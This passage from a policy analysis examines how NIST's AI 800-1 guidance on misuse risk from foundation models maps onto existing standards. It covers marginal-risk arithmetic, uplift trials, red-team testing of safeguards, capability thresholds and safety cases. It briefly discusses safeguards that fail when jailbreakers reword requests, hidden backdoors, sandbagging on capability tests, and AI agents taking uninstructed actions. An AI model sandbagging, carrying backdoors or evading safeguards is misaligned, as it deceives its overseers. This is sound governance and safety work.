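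The Institute for Security and Technology proposed adding a Practice 6.6, in which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed and why safeguards failed, and then improve their methods. The second draft covers part of this by recommending regular checks on detection systems, but the existing standards cover more. ISO 31000 includes monitoring and review at every stage, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits and the correction of failures. NIST could therefore refer to one of these standards and add only examples specific to misuse.

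The standards also offer more on privacy than the draft does. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends monitoring for misuse "while maintaining privacy of users" but says little about how. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned against indiscriminate access to users' conversations and recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information. When a company designs its monitoring, it could use the process in SP 800-37 for assessing privacy risks and the controls in SP 800-53 for addressing them.

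### Objective 7: disclose how the company manages misuse

Most records the standards require, such as the security plans and test results under SP 800-37, stay inside the company. Under GOVERN 4.2 in the AI RMF, teams also communicate about their systems' impacts "more broadly", but a company could do this without publishing any test results.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends regular public reports, for example with each major new version of a model. The reports would cover evaluation methods and results, safeguards, and training data, except where disclosure would create risks or make a safeguard useless. For the form of the reports, the institute refers to political commitments that AI companies made to the White House and at international meetings, not to an ISO standard.

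A company can draw on its internal records when writing public documents but should not simply publish them. The Center for Democracy & Technology points out that the best format for outsiders differs from the best one for internal record-keeping, and it asked the institute to explain the purpose of each recommended document. The crosswalk would also be more useful if it explained each record's purpose, because two records with the same content may serve different readers.

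### Common errors

People often match provisions by title, which can mislead them. Objective 6 and the last step of SP 800-37 both have "monitor" in their names, but SP 800-37 is mainly about whether controls still work, while AI 800-1 is about what people do with the model. Practice 2.2 is even easier to misread because it recommends "the NIST RMF". SP 800-37 is titled *Risk Management Framework*, but the endnote shows that the institute meant the AI RMF.

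A citation also does not prove that a document covers the practice. In Practice 3.1, the institute cites SP 800-53 to help developers judge how likely a theft is, but SP 800-53 does not specify which controls to choose for a model of a given strength. The appendix on cyber misuse cites ISO/IEC 27001 in a passage on classifying attackers, but that standard sets requirements for managing information security and does not classify attackers.

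ISO 31000, SP 800-37 and AI 800-1 count different effects as "risk", and the errors this causes are the hardest to notice. Although the institute credits the second draft's definition to the AI RMF, that definition mentions only harm and omits the positive consequences that the AI RMF allows for. A company that copies a "low risk" rating from one document to another could unintentionally change whose losses it counts.

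### Which standards the drafts cite

Part of the Chamber's complaint was factual and can be tested by counting. The table covers standards, frameworks and catalogues of controls, but not research papers or NIST's reports on particular models.

| Document | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI Profile | Yes | Yes |
| SP 800-30 | No | Yes |
| SP 800-53 | No | Yes |
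| SSDF | No | Yes, through its AI supplement, SP 800-218A |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | No | Yes, in the cyber appendix |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No | Yes, in the cyber appendix |
| SP 800-37 | No | No |
| ISO 31000 | No | No |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had seen only the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, which cites one of the four documents on the Chamber's list, the AI RMF. The Chamber was right about the other three if using a standard means citing it. Its complaint is stronger if using a standard means showing a company which parts it can reuse, because none of the draft's 21 practices refers to a specific provision of any standard. For security, the institute recommended only "U.S. government cybersecurity guidance and applicable international standards", without naming any.

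The second draft cites two of the Chamber's four documents, counting SP 800-218A as part of the SSDF. It cites ISO/IEC 27001 only in an endnote to the last appendix. Of the seven documents the draft cites, ISO/IEC 27001 is the only one that qualifies as a voluntary consensus standard.

The second draft has more citations, but it is not closer to the AI RMF in every way. The institute removed a passage that described the guidance as building on that framework and named all four of the framework's functions.

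### What else changed between the drafts

The number of practices fell from 21 to 20 because the institute moved one of them, on comparing the risk of theft with the company's tolerance for it, into its security advice. Several smaller wording changes affect the crosswalk more.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| A release whose risk the company cannot manage | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
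| The last resort during development | Possibly not developing the model at all | Possibly delaying development |
| Red teams | Use external experts independent of the developer | Consider independence along with expertise and other factors |
| Who receives information about risk management | Independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Other developers, deployers and companies in the supply chain |
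| Who can report problems | Employees and contractors | The public as well |
| Marginal risk | One recommendation on assessing impact | Part of the document's scope, with methods in the appendices |

The first four changes make the guidance less demanding for developers, and the change to reporting makes it more demanding. A crosswalk made from the first draft would therefore need new entries even where a practice kept its number and title.

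The change on marginal risk is the one that most clearly matches a request from the Chamber. But on the same day, *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024) pointed to the same government report on open models, and SIIA suggested a marginal risk framework for distinguishing between types of models. The institute had also already cited research on marginal risk in its first draft.

Other groups saw their influence in the revision. The AI Alliance said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for Democracy & Technology recognised several of its themes in the new draft, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback. They may all be right, since many of the comments overlapped.

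### How to calculate marginal risk

In the cyber appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a simple formula for rare events with severe consequences:

marginal risk = impact × (likelihood with the model − likelihood without it)

Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost $20 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A new model raises that chance to 3%. The marginal risk is 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million a year. The total risk rises from $200 million to $600 million a year.

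A company that uses SP 800-30 might not notice if a model's release raised the likelihood of harm from 1% to 3%. NIST's lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 4 on a scale of 100, so if the company reads these numbers as percentages, both likelihoods count as very low. If the impact is very high, the risk is low in NIST's example table both before and after the release, although the expected loss has tripled.

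A smaller increase could have more effect on the rating.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Marginal risk | Likelihood rating | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1% to 3% | $400 million | Stays very low | Stays low |
| Rises from 4% to 5% | $200 million | Very low to low | Low to moderate |

Five broad levels are useful for sorting many risks quickly, but they hide changes within a level and exaggerate changes that cross a boundary. This matters particularly for advanced models, because their worst effects are often unlikely events that the model makes somewhat more likely. A developer could keep the process in SP 800-30 and either divide the lowest level into smaller ones or record the change in likelihood next to the rating.

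The example does not prove that SP 800-30 is wrong or that a dollar figure is more accurate. NIST does not define the bands as percentages, and it allows organisations to adapt them. The $400 million also depends entirely on estimates that nobody can check closely. If experts put the chance with the model anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, the marginal risk would range from $100 million to $1 billion a year.

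The formula suits single disasters better than common crimes such as ransomware. For those, the institute suggests estimating how much the model would increase the current yearly cost. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If these attacks now cost $2 billion a year, the marginal risk would be 0.25 × $2 billion, or $500 million a year. The institute warns that the true effect could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to attack, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

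Marginal risk also depends on the order in which companies release their models, because the institute counts existing models among the tools attackers already have. If one company's model had raised the chance of the grid attack to 3%, and a second company then released an equally capable model, the second model's marginal risk would be zero, even though the total risk would still be $600 million a year. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests considering both the baseline and the marginal risk. A developer that records both can see when its contribution looks small only because others have made the attack more likely.

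## Decide what has to be written specially for advanced models

The marginal risk formula uses two likelihoods, one with the model and one without it. The general standards include no method for estimating either one for an unreleased model, so a drafter has to supply it.

The misuse guidance has five such gaps: forecasting what a model will be able to do, describing who might misuse it, testing its dangerous capabilities, testing its safeguards, and leaving a margin of safety. Researchers are much further along with some of these than others, so a drafter should not describe them all with equal confidence.

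### Forecasting a model's abilities

Developers make their first forecast before training, using evidence about proxy models, which are similar models already in use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing proxies that many people use and researchers have studied. Developers should find out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The institute also suggests looking at models much weaker or stronger than the planned one. If a weaker model already helps criminals write ransomware, the developer should test whether the new one does too.

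A drafter has to specify what the developer compares and records. At a minimum, the record should name the proxy, list the differences in size, training data and computing power, and give a range for each ability. The guidance should also explain what to do when a range includes something dangerous. The institute sensibly recommends testing more often during training and considering whether to prepare more safeguards. It doesn't say how different a proxy can be before the comparison stops being useful, and probably nobody could yet.

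Forecasting is the least settled of the five methods. More data and computing power often make a model better overall, but the institute warns that they have an "uncertain relationship" to its capabilities. A developer can be fairly sure that its next model will write better code, but not that it will complete the one step of a ransomware attack that the last model kept getting wrong. For now, the best a drafter can do is have developers write down their forecasts and compare them with later test results, so that after a few models they at least know how far off their forecasts tend to be.

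### Writing threat profiles

The format of a threat profile is fairly settled, because security teams already describe attackers, their methods and the likely damage. A drafter mainly has to add what the model contributes to each step of the attack.

Coverage is harder because a general-purpose model has so many uses that no developer can prove its list of threats is complete. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers describe how they chose their threat profiles, why they consider the coverage adequate and how they will update the list. A drafter probably could not demand more of a single company.

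The drafter could do more of this work itself by publishing a minimum set of threat profiles. This would help developers because, as the institute acknowledges, information about some weapons risks may be closely guarded, and a developer may not have access to the experts it needs. A shared set would also make test results easier to compare, because two companies that imagine different attackers will build different tests. Companies might treat the minimum as the whole list, so the guidance should tell them to add threats specific to their own products.

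### Evaluating capabilities

A test score means little unless the reader knows which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had and how many attempts it was allowed. Guidance on capability evaluations must require at least these details. The U.S. AI Safety Institute goes further and suggests describing each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. It also recommends testing during training, after training and once the model is part of a product, because a model can do more with a product's tools than it can alone.

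Automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, are the most developed kind of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft AI 800-2 for comment until 31 March 2026, still describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, an international network of government bodies has published a list of key practices that also includes open questions.

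Some of the unsolved problems are basic. NIST notes that some reports of benchmark results omit error bars and that many evaluations lack relevant baselines, such as human performance. It also still lists how and when to use AI systems to test other AI systems as an open question.

Even a well-run benchmark may not measure what the developer wants to know. *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem. It was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, and gives their own views, not GovAI's. A model might do well on a test of weapons knowledge only because it memorised the answers. Or it might have the knowledge, but its users might fail to extract it or benefit from it. A drafter should therefore have developers explain, for each test, how a good or bad score would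 change their estimate of real harm.

### Measuring uplift: the November 2026 draft

Uplift studies come closer to measuring real harm because they examine what people achieve with a model, not just what the model produces. The newest federal guidance on measurement, SP 2400-801, is about these studies. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 24 November 2026.

A typical uplift study is a randomised trial. Researchers give everyone the same task and randomly assign them to two groups, one with ordinary tools and the model, the other with ordinary tools only. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. If a task is dangerous, researchers substitute a harmless one that needs similar skills.

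Suppose 12 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 8 out of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12. The model might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate. Uplift is even harder to detect when successes are rare. Researchers would need nearly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Few developers could recruit that many people with the right background for a laboratory task lasting weeks, so they will often have to measure progress on intermediate steps instead.

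The developer then has to convert uplift into risk. If 50 people a year attempted an attack and their success rate rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. The trial supplies the percentages, but the number of attempts has to come from intelligence or crime data, or from a guess.

Uplift studies also have practical problems. People in the comparison group may secretly use another AI model, participants get better at using AI, and the company may replace the model before the study ends. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the challenges of such studies. Emerging solutions include standard task libraries and evaluation infrastructure that tracks versions.

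Results also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 study of laboratory work and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on practice, may therefore not be the only reason the study found no uplift. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so a developer can no longer cite the 2025 result as evidence that its current model is harmless, though a lack of tacit knowledge might still hold novices back.

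Anyone commenting on SP 2400-801 by the February deadline could therefore check what it recommends on:

- the tools available to the comparison group, including older AI models
- how the participants' skills compare with those of a likely attacker
- the number of participants and the uncertainty of the result
- the exact model, and whether its safeguards were on
- when a new model or better tools should prompt a new study

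The last item matters most for guidance on misuse, because a developer will be tempted to reuse an expensive study that came out well.

### Testing safeguards

A red team that tests safeguards needs a clear goal and a measure of success. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that the developer compensate by making the team's task easier. The developer should also consider different levels of access, from a chat window to the model's weights, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

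The team often cannot ethically attempt the real harm, so it has to try a substitute task. The institute says that the substitute should be at least as easy as the real attack. If the team fails at an easier task, an attacker would probably fail at the harder one. If the substitute is harder than the real attack, the team's failure doesn't show that an attacker would fail. Drafters could easily leave this rule out, and tests without it would tend to make models look safer than they are.

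Methods for judging the results are much less settled. The institute warns that few techniques exist for evaluating whether safeguards are adequate in real-world conditions, and that models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request. Even a test in which every attack fails proves little. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by criminals would produce about 100 successes. The number could be higher, because real attackers learn from each other and their attempts are therefore not independent.

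Guidance should have developers report the number and variety of attempts to get around a model's safeguards along with the test result, and repeat the test when someone publishes a new way around them. It should also require developers who describe a safeguard as effective to say against whom.

### Setting a margin of safety

The margin of safety in the second draft is a good idea, but the draft gives no method for setting it. A developer can follow the advice to leave a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks and still choose almost any number.

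A drafter can at least specify the margin's unit and the reasons for it. Suppose a company decides that it needs stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of realistic attack tasks. Its tests can be off by 5 percentage points either way, and its earlier models gained 10 points after release as users found better prompts and tools. The company should act at 35%, because a model that scores 35% might really be at 40% and could reach 50% within months.

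These figures are invented, and a company with only two or three earlier models would have little basis for the 10 points. But outsiders could challenge each part of the margin separately, which they couldn't do if the company said only that it had been cautious. They could also check the margin later against the model's actual improvement.

### Which models need this treatment

This testing is expensive, so the guidance has to be clear about which models need it. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, that developers had released at least 180 models that met the draft's criterion of tens of billions of parameters and self-supervised training. About 120 remained after they excluded narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks at the time.

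The size criterion therefore does little to identify dangerous models, and a developer cannot apply the rest of the definition without some of the testing that the guidance is supposed to prescribe. A company might apply all seven objectives to a harmless model out of caution, or decide that its model is not covered and never run the tests.

The researchers suggested leaving some ambiguity about which models the guidance covers but naming clear cases. The guidance could include any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and exclude models that only produce images. Developers of models above the threshold would apply the most extensive practices, and other developers could use lighter versions with fewer and less detailed threat profiles.

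(Anyone who borrows their proposed wording should correct one slip. In the suggested text for the draft's scope, the "most capable" models are those trained with *less* than 10²⁶ operations, which would reverse the whole scheme.)

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says in the scope section of its second draft that implementation may vary with the developer's size and resources, but it does not use the computing threshold there. That is unfortunate, because a developer's size does not determine whether its models are dangerous.

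Computing power is an imperfect measure too, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, and it would miss specialised biological design tools that need far less of it. They wanted NIST to say that parts of the guidance might suit such tools even though they are not foundation models. It is probably most practical to screen models by computing power, then use cheap capability tests to include some models below the threshold and exempt some above it. A drafter would have to justify the 10²⁶ figure again, because the order that contained it is no longer in force and the estimate of 180 models is more than two years old.

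### The case for tailoring

Besides addressing the scope, Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to add practices that developers of the most capable models were already starting to use. Their comments are the most detailed argument for writing guidance specially for advanced models.

#### Capability thresholds

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft told developers to estimate the risk of releasing a model and compare it with the level of risk they would not accept. Schuett and colleagues objected that risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. They also found that the draft used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" without defining either, and proposed the following terms. The examples apply their definitions to the ransomware case.

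| Term | What defines it | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | A release may add no more than $10 million a year to expected ransomware losses |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, and which mitigations are then adequate | If a novice can make working ransomware with the model, the company must first show that its safeguards withstand a skilled red team |
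| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations | The company will not release a model that can attack a hospital's network from start to finish by itself |
| Training compute threshold | Computing resources used in training | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations gets the full set of tests |

Under a capability threshold, a developer may release a model only if tests show that it lacks the dangerous capability or if adequate mitigations are in place. The researchers prefer capability thresholds because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but would use them mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one input to a broader judgement.

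Setting a capability threshold still requires an unreliable risk estimate, because somebody has to judge that a novice with working ransomware is an unacceptable risk and one with half-working ransomware is not. But the company makes that judgement before it knows how the new model will score, when a release date and a marketing budget don't yet depend on the answer. Outsiders can also check whether a model crossed a published threshold much more easily than they can check an estimate of $10 million.

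The approach works less well when several modest capabilities combine into a dangerous one, or when a model is just below a threshold set with little evidence. The researchers admit that no best practices exist for setting thresholds, and that most developers seem to use "a somewhat unstructured process". They propose that NIST recommend roughly that process, which starts with threat profiles and then uses uplift studies and risk thresholds to define capability levels.

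The U.S. AI Safety Institute adopted much of this reasoning in its second draft, which has developers match mitigations to expected capabilities. But the draft does not tell them to name the test result that would trigger each mitigation, so a developer can keep raising the threshold as the model improves. One added sentence could require developers to name that result and still let each company choose its own.

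#### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer publishes its thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. By the time Schuett and colleagues wrote their comments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. Another 13 developers had signalled plans to do so by February 2025, under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

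The researchers wanted NIST to recommend such frameworks for the most capable models and to make its guidance compatible with the Seoul commitments. They also suggested adopting some of the commitments' details, such as assessing how close a model is to a threshold and explaining how outsiders take part in the assessment. They argued that aligning the guidance with the commitments would reduce the burden on companies and help NIST identify measures companies had already taken or promised.

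The Chamber of Commerce had also wanted NIST to build on what companies already did. It meant the risk and security procedures of business in general, while the GovAI researchers meant the Seoul commitments, made by a small number of AI developers. Those commitments are more relevant to the subject, but they are not a voluntary consensus standard, and each company writes its own framework. Referring to them would therefore not give the public a common level of protection, and NIST would still have to specify what a framework must contain.

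#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Schuett and colleagues point out that safety cases are common in nuclear energy, aviation and autonomous vehicles. They recommend that developers of the most capable models prepare one before each deployment and have it pass an internal review, with outside input where appropriate.

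In a first safety case for an AI model, the developer could argue that the model poses no unacceptable risk as long as it stays within certain capability thresholds, then use test results to show that it stays within them. The developer would also list the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. In the ransomware case, these might include a new jailbreak or the release of a version that can use hacking tools.

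A document that connects the test results to the release decision has an advantage over a checklist because the developer has to explain why its measures are sufficient, not just show that it carried them out. A company could follow and record every practice in AI 800-1 and still not have such a document. Those practices already produce most of the evidence for one, and the authorizing official in SP 800-37 would be a natural person to sign it.

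A weak safety case can still look convincing. The simple version depends completely on the thresholds being right, and the developer who writes the argument wants to release the model. The review therefore matters at least as much as the document, and it would always be better with outsiders involved. Other industries already use safety cases, so a drafter who wants them should look at how those industries write and review them before inventing a format for AI.

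### The case for restraint

SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) recommends more caution based on the same facts. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, wrote that "technical guidance and formal standards" for achieving the draft's objectives "do not yet exist" and that work on understanding and mitigating misuse risk is in its infancy.

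SIIA therefore asked NIST to provide technical guidance on each practice. Where none was available, it wanted NIST to call the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow. SIIA was concerned that companies cannot set a sensible risk tolerance if they can't measure the risk, and it expected people to take "managing risk" to mean eliminating any possibility of harm. It also feared that lawmakers might make the practices compulsory.

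The association also thought the draft treated advanced models as too similar. How easily a developer can follow a practice depends on how much access it gives to its model. A developer that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse and close accounts, but one that has published the weights can do neither. SIIA listed several levels of access in between, such as letting customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

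SIIA was right about measurement in 2024, and the tentative titles of NIST's 2026 evaluation guidance suggest it is still partly right. Schuett and colleagues agreed that best practices for estimating risk and setting thresholds did not exist, but they concluded, contrary to SIIA, that NIST should offer suggestions because developers had nothing else to go on. A rough test is usually better than none, and developers were going to release models either way.

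The label "aspirational" would also be too crude, because it would cover both threat profiles, which any competent security team can write today, and forecasts of a future model's abilities. Companies might feel free to skip everything with the label, including the tests that matter most for weapons and cyberattacks. A short note on each practice would be more useful. It could give the method's status (established, in use but poorly validated, or still a research problem) and when NIST will review it. This would give SIIA most of what it asked for without suggesting that difficult practices are optional.

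### Two letters on the same day

The Chamber of Commerce and SIIA, both business federations, commented on the draft in letters to NIST dated 9 September 2024. The Chamber complained that NIST had ignored existing standards, while SIIA said that standards for the draft's objectives did not exist.

The Chamber and SIIA were talking about different things. All four documents on the Chamber's list describe processes for which standards existed, such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks, choosing controls and reviewing the results. SIIA was writing about methods for mapping and measuring misuse, such as finding out whether a model helps with a weapon or whether a safeguard works. No standards for those methods existed, in the Chamber's four documents or elsewhere.

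Both letters were too sweeping. SIIA's statement covered all the objectives, even though NIST had a catalogue of controls for protecting a model from theft. The Chamber did not acknowledge that a company could follow all four of its documents without learning how to test a model. SIIA was also somewhat inconsistent, since the end of its letter mentions companies "already complying with existing marginal risk standards", though it is very unlikely to have meant formal standards.

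### Do the later comments fit this explanation?

If standards existed for process but not for measurement, comments on the second draft should mostly ask for new text on measurement, and comments about process should be easy to address with existing standards. The actual comments fit this pattern only roughly.

Existing standards already include the kind of review that the Institute for Security and Technology proposed, in which developers study the misuse they caught and missed. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), however, the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for independent experts and considered the existing standard too weak.

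The Institute for Security and Technology's other proposal, to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, is a clear exception because it needs new text but has little to do with measurement. The Center for AI Policy welcomed more detail on timelines across the AI life cycle. Those timelines are also a matter of process, but they depend on how developers train a model, and general standards have no reason to mention a model that may be dangerous before its training is finished.

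Some existing process standards are based on assumptions that do not hold for advanced models, such as that insiders are human, that an incident involves an outside attacker, or that testing begins when the system is finished. A drafter can keep the structure of such a standard but has to rewrite the parts that depend on those assumptions.

Federal agencies have since worked in much this way. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions during training or testing. The agencies based them on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident response guide, SP 800-61, and cite specific parts of the framework throughout. NIST issued a separate draft the next month on measuring uplift, for which no comparable standard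 was available.

### A rule for each part of the guidance

Choosing between existing and new text is easier for a single practice than for a whole document. A drafter should write down the result the practice has to achieve, then ask these questions in order, stopping at the first yes.

| Question | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Would a company achieve the result by following an existing provision and adding misuse to its scope? | Adopt the provision, cite its number and edition, and say what to add | Controls on access to model weights, from SP 800-53 |
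| Does an existing provision describe the right task but assume the wrong attacker, object or test for success? | Adapt it and list each change | Insider threat controls that also cover AI agents |
| Is there a method that several organisations have tried and described? | Write new text that explains the method and its limits | Automated capability tests |
| None of these | Write new text that states the result and the evidence, mark it as provisional and set a review date | Forecasts of a model's abilities; the margin of safety |

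Adopting an existing document comes first because it costs companies the least and fits the 1995 Act's preference for consensus standards. Where a consensus standard and a NIST document would both work, the drafter should choose the consensus standard or explain why not.

Misuse guidance could not adopt the October incident response practices unchanged. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which the agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. The ransomware customer told the model what to do, so that case falls outside the definition. A drafter could keep the five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) but would have to change the definition and add signs of misuse by customers.

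NIST seems to be taking both routes for incident management. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered harm from misuse as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST's areas for future work include updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources for model developers. Doing both is reasonable because a hospital that uses an AI model and the company that trained it need different instructions for the same incident.

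### Where the rule fails

Provisions that work separately may not work together. A drafter could adopt the risk evaluation step from ISO 31000 and add an excellent new uplift test. A developer might then carefully measure how much its model helps with ransomware and still decide that a hospital's losses from an attack do not affect its own objectives. Checking one practice at a time would not reveal this problem, so the drafter should also test the finished guidance on a few complete cases, from the first forecast to the response after an attack.

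The rule does not help decide how much risk is acceptable. None of the standards contains a suitable limit, and better measurement would not produce one, because the question is partly about what people will tolerate. Schuett and colleagues suggest several starting points, including limits from other industries, surveys of the public, and weighing harms against benefits. These can give very different answers, and choosing between them is a political decision that a technical agency may not want to make.

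The answers also depend on who gives them. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will tend to find existing provisions close enough, while an organisation that designs AI tests will tend to see a need for new provisions, and both may be sincere. Publishing a sentence of reasons for each choice would let others challenge it, but the choice would still require judgement.

A drafter who sorts the practices in December 2026 should expect to reclassify some of them within a year, probably starting with those that depend on uplift studies. An update of SP 800-61 could let NIST adopt without changes a practice that it now has to adapt, and a test that works for a chatbot may fail for an agent that works unsupervised for days.

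## Choose how the guidance connects to the standards

After deciding which practices to adopt, adapt or write from scratch, a drafter has to choose what kind of document to put them in. The choice determines whether the drafter matches the guidance to existing standards once or every company has to do it separately. It also affects how soon the guidance goes out of date. NIST and others have tried five kinds of document.

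| Form | Cost to the writer | Gain to the user | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate document with references | Must write everything, including general steps that standards already cover | One text, in the order in which a developer works | Users have to find the overlaps themselves |
| Crosswalk | Little new text, but a fresh check whenever either document changes | Shows which existing procedures count | Readers mistake a rough match for an exact one |
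| Profile | Must fit every practice under another document's headings | Extends a framework the company already uses | Scatters one subject over many headings, and needs rewriting when the framework changes |
| Overlay | Must adapt controls one at a time | Security staff can add the entries to their existing plans | Omits whatever the control catalogue was not built for |
| Draft for a standards body | Long preparation, then loss of control over the text | May become a consensus standard | Arrives late, or covers only what the members could agree on |

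### A separate document with references

AI 800-1 takes this form, which let the U.S. AI Safety Institute put the practices in the order a developer needs them and add appendices on measurement without first finding a place for them in the AI RMF. A company with no risk management programme can start on the first page, but each company that already has one must work out the overlaps itself.

Another weakness is that when an agency publishes several such documents, each with its own scope, a problem can fall outside all of them. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) described such a gap in comments to NIST on the security of AI agents. An agent can cause harm even when it has permission to act and nobody has hacked or misused it.

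AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, and SP 800-218A leaves out deployment and operation. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, leaves out failures that no adversary caused. The first draft of the Generative AI Profile mentioned wrongly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, but NIST dropped that wording from the final version. Anthropic considers each decision reasonable on its own.

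A drafter can find such a gap by listing the exclusions in the related documents' scope statements and looking for any subject that they all leave to other documents. References in the text would not reveal the gap, because they point to what other documents contain.

### A crosswalk

A crosswalk needs the least new writing. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about its planned control overlays, suggests one that would map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and AI 800-1. It would save developers much of the matching work, but NIST marked the idea "resources pending".

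The work also grows quickly with the number of documents. The second draft of AI 800-1 cites seven standards and frameworks. Connecting all eight documents directly to each other would take 28 crosswalks (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and a new edition of any one document would affect seven of them. Using one of the eight as a common reference would take only seven crosswalks.

NIST mostly uses its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 as that common reference. The CSF lists outcomes an organisation should reach to manage cybersecurity risk, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of SP 800-61, is a profile of the CSF. It describes an online NIST tool that links the CSF outcomes to SP 800-53 controls and other guidance.

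Mapping documents through a common reference saves work but loses precision. For example, an SP 800-53 control for spotting hijacked accounts and an AI 800-1 practice for spotting requests for malware could both match a broad CSF outcome on monitoring. A reader who followed those links might conclude that a company with the control had also adopted the practice. The crosswalk should therefore rate how close each match is, and readers should check both original provisions before relying on it.

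### A profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* shows what AI 800-1 might have looked like as a profile. Researchers at Berkeley adapted the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large general-purpose models. Version 1.1 came out in January 2025, the same month as the second draft of AI 800-1.

The guidance follows the AI RMF's headings. A company that already keeps records for MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, can look under the same heading in the Berkeley profile and find advice to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. The researchers also chose nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using the profile. These steps draw on 11 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, so a developer doesn't have to decide which of the 72 matter most.

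A profile can add new ideas as well as select existing ones. The researchers recommend that a developer take responsibility for any risk management task for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. They also tested the guidance retrospectively on foundation models and published a separate crosswalk to standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments. A drafter can therefore combine two of the five forms, a profile and a crosswalk.

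The borrowed headings do not always suit the subject. Protecting a model's weights is not a form of measurement, but advice on it appears under MEASURE 2.7 because that is where the AI RMF deals with security. Hidden backdoors come up under both MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 2.7. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, comes up under GOVERN 2.1 and MAP 5.1. A reader who wants everything on one threat has to look in several places, whereas AI 800-1 could give the threat its own section.

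A profile also depends on a framework that someone else may control. The Berkeley profile has a section for GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. The AI Action Plan made GOVERN 3 an obvious candidate for removal from the AI RMF. If NIST deletes or renumbers subcategories in the final version 2.0, the Berkeley researchers will have to reorganise their guidance even where nothing about advanced models has changed.

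Writing a profile of an existing framework can also be slow. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

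### An overlay on SP 800-53

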